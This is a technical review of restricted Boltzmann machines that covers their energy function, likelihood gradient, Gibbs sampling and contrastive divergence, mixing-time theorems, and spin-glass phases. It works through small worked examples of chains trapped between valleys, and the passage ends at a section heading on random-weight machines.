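# Spin-glass phases and sampling failures in the training of restricted Boltzmann machines

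## What a restricted Boltzmann machine is and why training it needs sampling

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic model with two layers of units. The visible units hold the data, for example the pixels of a black-and-white image or the mutations in a genome, and the hidden units create correlations among the visible ones. The model is called "restricted" because connections run only between the layers, not within them. Paul Smolensky described it in 1986 under the name Harmonium, and it became popular in the 2000s, after Geoffrey Hinton found an efficient way to train it and researchers began using it as a building block for deeper networks. With enough hidden units, an RBM can approximate any distribution over binary data arbitrarily closely (reviewed in Decelle and Furtlehner, 2020, *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*). Deep networks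 now often outperform RBMs, but *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) reviews their continued use on neural recordings, protein families and immune receptors, where biologists want to interpret the fitted weights.

Training adjusts the weights until samples from the model resemble the data. Each adjustment requires averages over the model's distribution. Nobody can compute these exactly for a machine of useful size, so practitioners estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling, running a random process whose long-run statistics match the model. The estimates are wrong when the process stays in one part of the space of configurations. Statistical physicists have terms for this failure because an RBM has the same mathematical form as a model of interacting magnetic atoms, and simulations of some of these models, called spin glasses, often get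 stuck. But a sampler can also get stuck in a machine without spin-glass behavior, because the data fall into well-separated clusters and the machine reproduces them correctly.

### The energy and the gradient

Write v for the states of the N_v visible units and h for the states of the N_h hidden units. Each configuration has an energy:

E(v, h) = − Σ_ia v_i w_ia h_a − Σ_i b_i v_i − Σ_a c_a h_a

Here w_ia is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit a, while b_i and c_a are biases, which tilt single units towards one value. The Boltzmann distribution turns energies into probabilities:

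p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(v, h)) over all configurations

Low energy means high probability. The normalising sum Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The data show only the visible units, so the probability of a data point v comes from summing p(v, h) over every hidden state. For D data points v(1), ..., v(D), the average log-likelihood is

L = (1/D) Σ_d log Σ_h exp(−E(v(d), h)) − log Z

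Training climbs this function by small steps along its gradient. To find the gradient for one weight, differentiate the two terms separately. In the first, the derivative of −E with respect to w_ia is v_i h_a, so each data point contributes Σ_h v_i h_a exp(−E) / Σ_h exp(−E). This ratio is the average of v_i h_a over the hidden states with the visible units fixed at the data point. In the second term, the derivative of log Z is Σ v_i h_a exp(−E) / Z, the average of the same product over the whole model distribution. Hence

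∂L/∂w_ia = ⟨v_i h_a⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_a⟩_model

The same steps give ⟨v_i⟩_data − ⟨v_i⟩_model for the visible biases and ⟨h_a⟩_data − ⟨h_a⟩_model for the hidden ones. Older texts call the two averages the "positive phase" and the "negative phase", but this report calls them the data average and the model average to avoid confusion with the thermodynamic phases discussed below. When the two averages agree for every parameter, the gradient vanishes and training stops. An error in the model average therefore not only slows training but also changes the parameter values at which it stops.

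The data average is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent of one another when the visible units are fixed, so a single formula gives the mean of each h_a. The structure helps only a little with the model average. For each state of the smaller layer, a formula gives the sum over the larger layer, but we still have to add up the results for every state of the smaller layer. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, put the amount of computation at about 2 to the power of the smaller layer's size. For a machine with 500 hidden units and the 784 pixels of a standard handwritten digit, that means about 10^150 terms.

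Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, point out that even approximate sampling is NP-hard for machines with negative weights beyond a critical strength, so no efficient algorithm exists for all such machines unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. This is a worst-case result, so particular machines, including some that training produces, may still be easy to sample.

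### Gibbs sampling and where to start it

The two-layer structure that makes the data average easy also supplies the standard sampler. Given the visible units, one draws all hidden units at once, each independently; given those hidden units, one draws all visible units at once. For units that take the values plus and minus 1,

P(h_a = +1 | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(c_a + Σ_i w_ia v_i)))

and the visible units follow the mirror-image formula. This is Gibbs sampling, and one such round is a sweep. Over many sweeps the chain visits configurations with the frequencies that the Boltzmann distribution prescribes. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, describe the usual estimate of the model average: run R chains in parallel, keep the last configuration of each, and average v_i h_a over those R configurations. The number of sweeps per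 training update, written k, sets the cost. In practice k is small, often around ten, so the starting point of the chains matters a great deal. Three choices are in use.

In contrastive divergence the chains start at data points. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed it as a different objective for models whose normalisation term is hard even to approximate. The method relies on the typical configurations of a well-trained machine resembling the data, so that a chain started at a data point is already near equilibrium and any drift away from the data over k sweeps indicates how to correct the weights. This premise is false early in training, when the model's typical samples lie far from the data. At every stage, chains that run for only a few sweeps around the data also never reach the rest of the space, so the procedure cannot lower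 the probability of a distant region where the model wrongly places it. Di Sarra and colleagues note that machines trained this way can reach a large likelihood and still be poor at generating data.

Persistent contrastive divergence starts each update's chains where the previous update's chains ended. Tieleman introduced it in 2008, in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, to draw samples from almost exactly the model distribution, and found that it outperformed plain contrastive divergence at equal speed. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so a chain that was close to equilibrium before the update should be close to it afterwards, and the sweeps accumulate over the whole of training. Béreux and colleagues compare the process to slow cooling, with the full set of parameters in place of the temperature. Decelle, Furtlehner and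 Seoane (2021) explain in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that the parameters must change much more slowly than the chains equilibrate. Slow cooling has the same requirement for the temperature.

The remaining choice is to start every chain from a random configuration at every update. Practitioners rarely do this because the chains must then equilibrate from scratch each time. Random starts are useful as a diagnostic because they carry no information from the data, so what the chains reach in k sweeps depends only on the model. A user who later generates samples from scratch also repeats the procedure used in training. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) lists contrastive divergence and its persistent form as the commonly used options.

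### Mixing time and ergodicity breaking

How large k must be depends on the mixing time, the number of sweeps a chain needs before its state no longer depends on where it started. Feng and colleagues use the mathematical definition, which compares the chain's distribution after t steps with the Boltzmann distribution. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum, over all configurations, of the absolute difference in probability. The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance falls below a chosen tolerance for the worst starting configuration. This definition suits proofs, but nobody can evaluate it for a trained machine with hundreds of units.

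Experimenters measure an autocorrelation function instead. Let x_i(t) be the mean of visible unit i given the hidden units at sweep t, and let x̄_i be its long-run average. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane compute

ρ(t) = C(t) / C(0), with C(t) = (1/N_v) Σ_i (x_i(t) − x̄_i)(x_i(0) − x̄_i)

from chains that have already run for a long while. The function starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the later state loses its resemblance to the earlier one. The fall is typically exponential, so fitting exp(−t/τ) yields a relaxation time τ, and a chain from an arbitrary start needs a few times τ to reach equilibrium. As a check, they also start one set of chains at the data and another at random, and record when the two sets give the same averages. In their experiments the mixing time grows as training proceeds, so a k that suffices at the start can later be too small.

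Ergodicity breaking is the extreme case, in which the chain stays in one part of the configuration space for longer than any feasible run. Strictly, the term applies only to infinitely large systems, where the chain never leaves. In a finite machine the chain would eventually leave, but the averages from any feasible run are still wrong. The chain is trapped in a valley, a set of high-probability configurations separated from other such sets by configurations of very low probability. The autocorrelation function can miss this trapping. If the chain stays in one valley for the whole run, the estimate of x̄_i is the average inside that valley, and ρ(t) measures only how quickly the chain moves within it, which may be very fast. Comparing chains from different starts is a safer test, provided that the starts fall in different valleys.

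### Three phases

The physics of magnets uses two numbers to distinguish different kinds of valleys. A magnetic atom, or spin, points up or down, like a unit that takes the values +1 and −1. An RBM is a set of such spins divided into two groups, with interactions only between the groups. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) describes the RBM as a bipartite spin-glass model. Multiplying all weights and biases by the same factor greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so an RBM with strong weights corresponds to a cold magnet.

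The singular value decomposition writes the weight matrix as a sum of singular modes, each with a strength, a pattern u over the visible units and a pattern over the hidden units. The magnetisation m measures how closely the visible units align with u. When u has unit length, m = (1/√N_v) Σ_i u_i v_i, averaged over the model's distribution. It is near zero when the visible units are not aligned with u, and its magnitude is of order one when they align with u or −u.

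The overlap q measures whether the units settle into preferred values, whatever those values are. For two configurations v and v′ drawn independently from the same machine, q = (1/N_v) Σ_i v_i v′_i. If each unit fluctuates freely, agreements and disagreements cancel and q is near zero. If each unit has a preferred value, q is positive even when the preferred values look random. Without biases, flipping every unit leaves the energy unchanged, so each valley has a mirror image, and averaging over both gives zero for both m and q. Physicists therefore evaluate m and q within one valley of the pair, or add a vanishingly small bias that selects it.

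Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, use these quantities, for the visible and the hidden layer, to define the phases of an RBM:

| Phase | m | q | State of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramagnetic | 0 | 0 | Almost independent fluctuations |
| Ferromagnetic | nonzero | nonzero | Alignment with one or more patterns in the weights |
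| Spin glass | 0 | nonzero | Frozen in arrangements that match no pattern |

The boundaries between phases are sharp only in the limit of very many units. Decelle and Furtlehner describe how each phase affects sampling. The paramagnetic phase is easy to sample. In the spin-glass phase, the time needed to escape the spurious valleys grows exponentially with the size of the system. In what they call the recall phase, the dominant valleys resemble the data, as they should, but a chain may still fail to pass from one valley to another when the barrier between them is high.

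Frustration makes a spin glass disordered, and three spins are enough to show it. Suppose each pair among the three contributes −1 to the energy when its spins point in opposite directions and +1 when they align. If the first spin is up and the second is down, the third must align with one of them, so no arrangement satisfies all three pairs. Of the eight configurations, the two with all spins aligned have energy +3, and the other six tie for the lowest energy, −1. If aligned pairs had the lower energy instead, there would be no frustration, and only two configurations, all up and all down, would tie for the lowest energy, −3.

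An RBM contains no triangles, since its connections run only between layers, but one with three visible and three hidden units can reproduce this triangle. Each hidden unit connects to a different pair of visible units, with weight w to one and −w to the other. Summing over the two states of a hidden unit multiplies the probability of a visible configuration by 2 cosh(2w) if the pair disagrees and by 2 if it agrees, so the visible units behave exactly like the frustrated triangle. Sampling does not get stuck in a system this small, because single flips that leave the energy unchanged connect the six lowest-energy configurations in a ring. It becomes difficult with many units and weights of random sign, where conflicts of this kind overlap everywhere and high barriers separate a very large number of unrelated compromises.

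### Two conventions for the units

Physicists usually let units take the values plus and minus 1, and machine-learning practitioners usually use 0 and 1. The energy has the same form in both, but the numbers differ. A 0/1 unit equals (1 + s)/2, where s is the corresponding plus-or-minus-1 unit. Substituting this for both units in a product with weight w′ gives

w′ v h = (w′/4)(1 + s + t + s t)

where t is the hidden counterpart of s. The last term shows that a 0/1 weight is four times the equivalent plus-or-minus-1 weight. The constant changes nothing, and the two middle terms move into the biases, so that a machine without biases in one convention has them in the other. *Noise-injected analog Ising machines enable ultrafast statistical sampling and machine learning* (2021) uses this substitution to run RBMs on hardware built from coupled spins.

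The factor of four can easily make papers seem to disagree when they don't. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner, who use plus-or-minus-1 units, find that a mode begins to order the machine when its strength reaches 1, while Bachtis and colleagues, who use 0/1 units, put the same threshold at 4. The choice of units also affects training, even though both conventions can express the same set of distributions. A gradient step on a 0/1 weight is equivalent to changing a weight and several biases together in the plus-or-minus-1 convention, so training follows a different path in each. Decelle and Furtlehner warn that naively switching to plus-or-minus-1 units on images of handwritten digits changes the training dramatically.

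### A machine with one hidden unit

Trapping is easy to calculate in a machine with N visible units v_i and a single hidden unit h, where every unit is +1 or −1, there are no biases, and every connection has the same weight w > 0. The energy is −w h Σ_i v_i. When h = +1, each visible unit is independently +1 with probability e^w / (2 cosh w), so its mean is tanh w. When h = −1, the signs reverse. The distribution therefore has two mirror-image clusters, and a chain moves between them when the hidden unit flips.

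How often does that happen? After any sweep, the visible units are a fresh draw given the current h. Measure each of them relative to h by setting s_i = h v_i, and let S be the sum of the s_i. A particular set of values s_1, ..., s_N has probability

e^(wS) / (2 cosh w)^N

The next sweep begins by redrawing the hidden unit. It receives the input w Σ_i v_i = w h S, so the probability that it takes the opposite value is

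e^(−wS) / (2 cosh(wS))

Multiply the two and the exponentials cancel. Summing over all 2^N sets of values then gives

P(flip) = (cosh w)^(−N) × 2^(−N) Σ_s 1/(2 cosh(wS))

The factor 2^(−N) together with the sum over s is an average over fair coin tosses. If M denotes the sum of N independent draws that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, then

P(flip) = (cosh w)^(−N) × mean of 1/(2 cosh(wM))

At w = 0 the formula gives one half, as it should for a hidden unit that ignores its input. For larger w the first factor takes over, and it shrinks exponentially with N. The average number of sweeps until a flip is 1/P(flip), since each sweep offers the same chance. For N = 100 the results are:

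| Weight w | Same weight in 0/1 units | Mean of a visible unit within a cluster | Chance of a flip per sweep | Mean wait in sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.0022 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.0000007 | 1.4 million |

At the modest weight of 0.5, each visible unit still takes the opposite value to the hidden unit about 27 per cent of the time. But the hidden unit responds to the sum of all hundred visible units, which lies around +46 or −46 with a standard deviation of about 9, and a flip requires that sum to come close to zero. Doubling the number of visible units to 200 at the same weight raises the wait for a flip to about 300 billion sweeps.

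The hidden unit by itself is a two-state chain, so its autocorrelation after t sweeps is exactly (1 − 2P(flip))^t. The relaxation time is about 14 sweeps at w = 0.2 and about 690,000 at w = 0.5. In a single chain of 10,000 sweeps at w = 0.5, the chance that the hidden unit flips even once is below one per cent. Without a flip, successive visible configurations are independent draws from the same cluster, so the measured autocorrelation drops to zero after one sweep and the sampler looks perfect, although it has sampled only half of the distribution.

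A chain trapped in one cluster still estimates the weight gradient correctly, because the product v_i h has the same mean, tanh w, in both clusters. The visible-bias gradient is wrong if all the chains sit in the upper cluster, because their average v_i is 0.46 while the true model average is 0. The update then pushes every visible bias down, even if the machine already fits its data.

Starting the chains at the data hides the error but does not correct it. Suppose 90 per cent of the data lie in the upper cluster and 10 per cent in the lower, while the machine, having no biases, assigns each cluster a probability of one half. The correct bias gradient is 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. Under contrastive divergence with k = 10, practically every chain stays in the cluster where it began, so the estimated model average reproduces the 90-to-10 split of the data, the estimated gradient is zero, and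 the proportions never improve. Persistent chains are little better at this weight, because at ten sweeps per update each chain crosses between clusters only once or twice in a training run of 200,000 updates.

*Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Roussel, Cocco and Monasson, 2021) analyses a close relative of this machine, with a Gaussian hidden unit that can take any real value and weights that shrink as 1/√N. It too has two mirror-image clusters once the weights pass a threshold, and Gibbs sampling again needs a time exponential in N to cross between them. Such small weights suffice because the Gaussian unit's value can grow with its input. If the hidden unit could only be plus or minus 1, weights that shrink as 1/√N would keep the crossing time bounded as N grew.

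The one-hidden-unit machine has no randomness in its weights and no frustration. Every weight is the same positive number, and setting h and all visible units to +1 gives every connection its lowest possible energy. Inside a cluster, m = tanh w and q = m² are both nonzero, so the order is ferromagnetic. A chain can still stay in one cluster for a million sweeps, so slow sampling alone is not enough to diagnose a spin glass. The diagnosis also needs evidence that the valleys are disordered, with q nonzero while m vanishes for every pattern in the weights.

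## Machines whose mixing time has been calculated

Mathematicians have proved how fast Gibbs sampling mixes for only a few kinds of RBM. The one they understand best has two full layers but is almost as simple as the machine with one hidden unit. Its mixing time changes abruptly at a known weight strength.

### A machine with one parameter

Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, consider n visible and n hidden units with values 0 and 1, no biases, and the same weight c/n on every connection, so c is the only parameter besides n. Activity in one layer encourages activity in the other if c is positive and suppresses it if c is negative.

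Because all the weights are equal, the hidden layer influences the visible layer only through the fraction x of hidden units that are on. Each visible unit receives the input cx and switches on with probability σ(cx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The fraction of visible units that are on has mean σ(cx) and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.016 for n = 1,000. The hidden layer responds to the visible layer in the same way, so in a large machine each half-sweep, which redraws one layer, almost exactly follows the deterministic rule x → σ(cx).

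This rule has a single fixed point x*, a fraction that it leaves unchanged. Near x*, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, c x*(1 − x*). The deviation dies out if the slope lies between −1 and 1, and grows otherwise. For positive c the slope always stays below 1. For negative c it reaches −1 at a critical value. To find it, write u = −c x*, so that x* = 1/(1 + e^u). A slope of −1 then means u(1 − x*) = 1, or

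u e^u / (1 + e^u) = 1

The solution is u ≈ 1.278, which gives x* ≈ 0.218 and a critical c of −u/x* ≈ −5.87.

Below the critical value, the fraction jumps from one side of x* to the other at every step, and the jumps grow until the fraction alternates between two values. At c = −8 these are about 0.44 and 0.03. The machine has two valleys. In one, 44 per cent of the visible units and 3 per cent of the hidden units are on, and in the other the percentages are swapped. A full sweep applies the rule twice, and this doubled rule has an attracting fixed point in each valley and a repelling one between them, at x* ≈ 0.185. To change valley, the chain must reach x* by chance. The equilibrium probability of a fraction x is proportional to C(n, nx)(1 + e^(cx))^n, where C(n, nx) is the number of ways to choose which units are on. With c = −8 and n = 1,000, x* is more than 10^13 times less probable than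 either attracting point.

Kwon and colleagues proved that the mixing time follows the deterministic rule:

| Value of c | Fixed points of a full sweep | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| Above −5.87 | One, attracting | At most of order log n |
| Equal to −5.87 | One, weakly attracting | At least 2n^γ for any γ below 1/4, at most of order n^5 |
| Below −5.87 | Two attracting, one repelling | At least e^(ψn)/8, where ψ > 0 depends on c |

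The exponential bound has a short proof. If the rule multiplies deviations near x* by a factor of size κ > 1, a chain that is ε below x* should land at least κε above it. It can land closer than ε only if the random fluctuation exceeds (κ − 1)ε, which has probability at most 2 exp(−2n(κ − 1)²ε²). A chain that starts with all units off therefore keeps alternating for a time exponential in n, and a chain that starts with all units on alternates out of step with it. As long as the two disagree, at least one of them is far from equilibrium. At the critical point, the mixing time is only known to lie between about n^(1/4) and n^5.

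As in the one-hidden-unit machine, a trapped chain gives the correct weight gradient but the wrong bias gradient. Its average for a visible unit is 0.44 or 0.03, depending on the valley, while the true model average is 0.24.

### Positive weights

The slow cases in this family all have negative weights, but relabeling the hidden units as h′ = 1 − h makes the weights positive. They become |c|/n, and every visible unit gets a bias of −|c|. The distribution is the same apart from the labels, so Gibbs sampling is as slow as before. Positive weights alone therefore don't guarantee fast mixing, and any theorem that proves fast mixing for them needs a condition on the biases.

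Feng and colleagues proved a mixing-time bound for any RBM with 0/1 units in which every nonzero weight is at least some constant w_min > 0 and every bias is zero or positive. If n is the total number of units, a chain comes within total variation distance ε of equilibrium after at most order (log n)^C log(1/ε) steps, where C depends only on w_min. The weights can be arbitrarily large and need not follow any pattern. The theorem gives no value for C, so it limits how fast the mixing time can grow with n, but a practitioner cannot use it to calculate how many sweeps to run.

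The condition on the biases works because it rules out a stable state in which most units are off. If all units are off, each one receives an input of at least zero and switches on with probability at least one half. When the units are rewritten to take the values ±1, the same condition means that each unit's bias towards +1 is at least as strong as all its connections combined, so no arrangement of the other layer can make it favour −1.

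Feng and colleagues also allow slightly negative biases, as long as all of them stay above −w_min/2 by a fixed margin. The one-hidden-unit machine fails this condition. With 100 visible units and a weight of 0.5 in plus-or-minus-1 units, its weights in 0/1 units are 2, so the limit is −1. Its visible biases are exactly −1 and its hidden bias is −100. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the wait of 1.4 million sweeps does not contradict it.

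For a sampler that redraws one randomly chosen unit at a time, Feng and colleagues prove polynomial mixing for more negative biases, down to about −3.2 when all weights are 2. Beyond roughly that threshold, they note, sampling from general networks with positive weights is as hard as a counting problem that complexity theorists believe is intractable. They think the minimum weight w_min is an artefact of their proof. The theorem of Kwon and colleagues supports this view in one case. With no biases and weights of c/n, which shrink to zero as the machine grows, the mixing time is of order log n for every positive c.

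### Bounds for arbitrary weights

Tosh, in *Mixing Rates for the Gibbs Sampler over Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, a short paper whose full version appeared in 2016, proved a bound that allows weights of any sign and any biases. For each visible unit, add up the absolute values of its weights, and take the largest of these sums. Do the same for the hidden units, and let P be the product of the two maxima. If P is below 4, in 0/1 units, the mixing time is at most

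1 + ln(4N_v) / (ln 4 − ln P)

With 784 visible units and P = 2, this is under 13 sweeps.

The proof compares two chains that start from different points and use the same random numbers wherever possible. If the chains differ in one hidden unit, a visible unit's probability of being on differs between them by at most half the magnitude of the weight connecting the two units. Summing these differences over both layers shows that each sweep reduces the expected number of visible units in which the chains differ to at most P/4 of its previous value, until the chains coincide. The bound of half the weight can be tightened to a quarter, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, and the same argument then works up to P = 16.

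Even so, the condition is far from necessary. In the one-parameter machine P equals c², so Tosh's condition covers c between −2 and 2 and the sharper constant covers −4 to 4, while the true range is every c above −5.87. The bound depends only on the absolute values of the weights, so it is the same whether the weights reinforce one another or cancel.

Tosh also built machines that mix slowly even though every weight is small. Each is based on a configuration in which half of the units in each layer are on. A connection has weight +r if its two units have the same value in that configuration and −r if they differ, and all biases are zero. In this configuration, each unit receives a strong input towards its present value, so a chain that starts there almost never leaves. The configuration with every unit reversed is equally probable, so a chain must visit both to mix. With 100 units in each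 layer, weights of ±0.69 are enough to raise the mixing time above 10^12 sweeps.

This machine has as many negative weights as positive ones but no frustration. In plus-or-minus-1 units its biases are zero, and reversing the sign of the units that are −1 in the chosen configuration makes every weight positive. The result is a uniform ferromagnet with two valleys.

Tosh's upper bound holds only when the sums of absolute weights stay below a small constant, and the lower bound becomes vacuous when they grow more slowly than log n. Kwon and colleagues close the gap between these results, but only for uniform weights.

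### Hardness for every algorithm

A machine can be easy to sample even when Gibbs sampling is slow. The one-parameter machine can be sampled directly at any value of c by drawing the number of active hidden units from the n + 1 probabilities that the formula gives, choosing which units they are at random, and then drawing the visible layer. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, Long and Servedio (2010) proved that this is not possible for RBMs in general, under the standard assumption that RP ≠ NP, meaning that randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can turn the parameters of an arbitrary RBM into a sampler within total variation distance 1/12 of it. This holds even for machines with as many hidden units as visible ones.

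Their proof starts from the problem of choosing vectors x and h with entries ±1 to maximise Σ h_a A_ai x_i for a given square matrix A. Alon and Naor showed in 2004 that even approximating this maximum to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard. If A is the weight matrix of an RBM and its weights are large enough, the best configuration dominates the partition function Z, so a good estimate of Z reveals the maximum.

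A fast sampler would provide such an estimate. Samples from the machine show which value the first visible unit takes more often, and an extra hidden unit with a very large weight fixes it at that value. Samples from the new machine are used to fix the second unit in the same way, and the process continues through the remaining units. The product of the observed frequencies estimates the probability of the final visible configuration. The configuration's unnormalised probability is easy to compute, and dividing it by the estimated probability gives an estimate of Z, so a fast sampler would solve an NP-hard problem.

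The theorem requires very strong weights. Because there are 4^n configurations, the most probable one stands out only if the largest weights may grow faster than n. With 784 visible units, that means weights in the hundreds or more, far beyond what ordinary training produces, and Tosh gives this as the reason to study smaller weights. The NP-hardness results that Feng and colleagues cite for strong negative weights also leave the question open for RBMs, because they concern networks in general. In a two-layer machine, relabelling the states of one layer turns negative weights into positive ones with different biases.

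### Barriers and paths between valleys

Exponential lower bounds do not tell us how large the exponent is or which route a chain takes when it does cross. Roussel and colleagues calculated both for machines with a few valleys. Their simplest case is the variant of the one-hidden-unit machine with a Gaussian hidden unit h and weights w/√N. Summing over the hidden unit leaves a distribution that depends only on the magnetisation m, here the mean of the visible units. The probability of m is proportional to exp(−N f(m)), where

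f(m) = −w²m²/2 − S(m)

is the free energy per visible unit and S(m) is the entropy, the logarithm of the number of configurations with mean m, divided by N. For w above 1, f has two minima, at m* and −m*, and a local maximum at zero.

To find out how a chain gets from one minimum to the other, they wrote down the probability of an entire path of T sweeps. It is a product of factors, one for each redrawing of h or m, and each factor has the form exp(−N × cost). When N is large, the path with the lowest total cost accounts for nearly all the probability of crossing. This path has two stretches:

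- From zero down to −m*, the chain follows its average behaviour, m → tanh(w²m). This stretch costs nothing.
- From m* up to zero, the chain follows the same rule backwards, m → arctanh(m)/w². Each sweep costs exactly the rise in f.

The barrier has height Δf = f(0) − f(m*), so the probability of crossing it scales as exp(−NΔf). At w = 1.1, Δf is about 0.026. The expected wait, exp(NΔf) up to factors that grow more slowly, is about 14 sweeps for N = 100 and about 3 × 10^11 for N = 1,000. Most of that time passes in failed attempts to climb out of the valley, and the successful crossing is quick.

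The Metropolis algorithm, which proposes to flip one randomly chosen visible unit and accepts or rejects the flip according to the change in energy, has to cross the same barrier and has the same exponent. Gibbs sampling gets no better exponent from redrawing every visible unit at once, because a sweep hardly moves their mean even though it may change almost all of them. The hidden unit's new value, after rescaling, differs from the current m by only about 1/√N, and the redrawn visible units follow that value.

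The calculation extends to machines with several hidden units. In a Hopfield model, a model of memory whose valleys correspond to stored patterns, the barrier between two patterns again grows in proportion to N. If the hidden units share visible units, the route between two opposite valleys with the smallest total climb reverses the hidden units one at a time, stopping in shallower valleys on the way. Roussel and colleagues found that a small overlap between the groups of visible units lowers the total climb. In a simulation with 400 visible units and four hidden units arranged in a ring, the hidden units reversed in their order around the ring. The total climb determines the chance of a crossing without a long pause. A chain can also rest in the shallower valleys, so the typical wait depends on the highest pass, not the total climb.

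### Trapping in trained machines

Roussel and colleagues then trained RBMs on three kinds of data with two distinct classes. In each case the machine produced good samples, but the chain stayed in the class where it began:

- In Bars and Stripes, each image contains only bars or only stripes. After long training, chains got stuck in one bar or stripe pattern. After short training they could escape, but the images were noisy.
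- For handwritten zeros and ones, sampling worked well within each digit but did not cross between them. About half of the 200 hidden units responded to each digit, so a change of digit required many units to change together.
- In a set of artificial protein sequences, each designed to fold into one of two shapes, chains wandered among varied, realistic sequences for one shape and never reached the other.

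These are ferromagnetic valleys that the machines learned correctly. Machines trained on all ten digits do pass between zeros and ones, because the other digits provide intermediate valleys, and this supports that reading. More varied data can therefore make sampling easier.

To speed up mixing, Roussel and colleagues added moves that redraw one or two hidden units at a time after summing over the visible units. In the machine with one hidden unit, such a move flips the unit with probability one half, so the barrier disappears. In Bars and Stripes, with a penalty that made each hidden unit represent a single bar or stripe, the moves switched individual bars on and off but could not turn an image of bars into one of stripes. In the Hopfield model, redrawing pairs of hidden units was enough when each hidden unit represented one pattern. It failed when every pattern was spread over all the hidden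 units, which is what ordinary training usually produces. On the digits and proteins, the moves barely helped because too many correlated hidden units had to change together. To deal with this, the group later proposed stacked tempering, which uses further RBMs trained on the hidden units.

### From theorems to machines trained on data

The conditions of these theorems rarely hold during training. In a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units, the weights commonly start as random numbers with standard deviation 0.01. The sums of absolute weights are then about 4 for a visible unit and 6 for a hidden unit, so P is already above 25 and Tosh's bound does not apply, even with the sharper constant. Sampling still takes only a few sweeps, because the weights mostly cancel and the largest singular value is about 0.5, far below the value of 4 at which a mode starts to order a machine with 0/1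 units. Later, training produces weights of both signs, and once the machine contains frustration, no relabelling of its units can make all the weights positive, so Feng and colleagues' theorem does not apply either.

Mixing time is also a stricter measure than training requires, because it is defined for the worst starting configuration. Koehler, Lee and Vuong (2024), in *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization*, analysed chains that start at samples from the target distribution. If that distribution consists of k pieces, each of which the chain explores quickly, with barriers of any height between them, then chains started from on the order of k/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, come within total variation distance ε of the full distribution. The chains don't need to cross the barriers, because the starting samples already represent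 the pieces in the right proportions, so the time needed depends on how fast the chains move inside the pieces. The result still holds if the sampler makes small errors, and it covers machines with a few Gaussian hidden units, like those of Roussel and colleagues.

Koehler and colleagues mention contrastive divergence as a practical example of this kind of start. During training, however, the chains start from the data and are meant to sample the machine's distribution, so the theorem applies only to the extent that the two distributions agree. If the machine gives its valleys the wrong proportions, chains started at the data will not reveal the error, as in the 90-to-10 example. Starting at the data is therefore better suited to generating samples from a machine that already fits than to checking whether a machine fits.

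It does not always work, either. In *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, Risteski and Vuong (2026) constructed Ising models, networks of plus-or-minus-1 units with pairwise interactions, that are hard to sample even with the exact parameters and many genuine samples. Adding one hidden unit for each interacting pair turns any such model into an RBM, as in the frustrated triangle. The construction encodes a digital signature scheme, so each typical configuration contains a message with a valid signature, and producing a new signed message amounts to forgery. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, any efficient algorithm must either repeat signed messages from its training samples or produce configurations that the model almost never generates. The gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a hard model's interaction matrix can be arbitrarily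 close to 1, the known limit for efficient sampling. There is no reason to expect a machine fitted to digits to contain a signature scheme, but the result rules out any general guarantee that good training data make a machine easy to sample.

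## A machine with random weights

The theorems on mixing time apply either under strict conditions on the weights or to worst-case machines. To learn about a typical machine, physicists draw the weights at random and work out which properties nearly all draws share. Training also begins with random weights, so the calculation describes a real machine before its first update.

Suppose the units take the values plus and minus 1 and have no biases, and each weight is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ²/√(N_v N_h). Here σ sets the strength of the weights and is not the logistic function. With r = √(N_h/N_v), the input to a visible unit is a sum of N_h random terms with total variance σ²r, and the input to a hidden unit is a sum of N_v terms with total variance σ²/r. The inputs therefore stay finite as the machine grows with r fixed. The shortest loops of connections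 join two visible and two hidden units. On average, half of these loops are frustrated, meaning that the product of their four weights is negative.

This is the bipartite, or two-layer, version of a model that David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced in 1975, in which a random coupling links every pair of spins. Barra, Genovese and colleagues (2017), in *Phase Diagram of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Generalised Hopfield Networks*, traced the boundary of the paramagnetic phase for units that range from binary to Gaussian. Hartnett, Parker and Geist (2018), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Bipartite Spin Glasses and Neural Networks*, worked out the bipartite model's spin-glass phase because the model resembles the RBM.

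### The threshold at σ = 1

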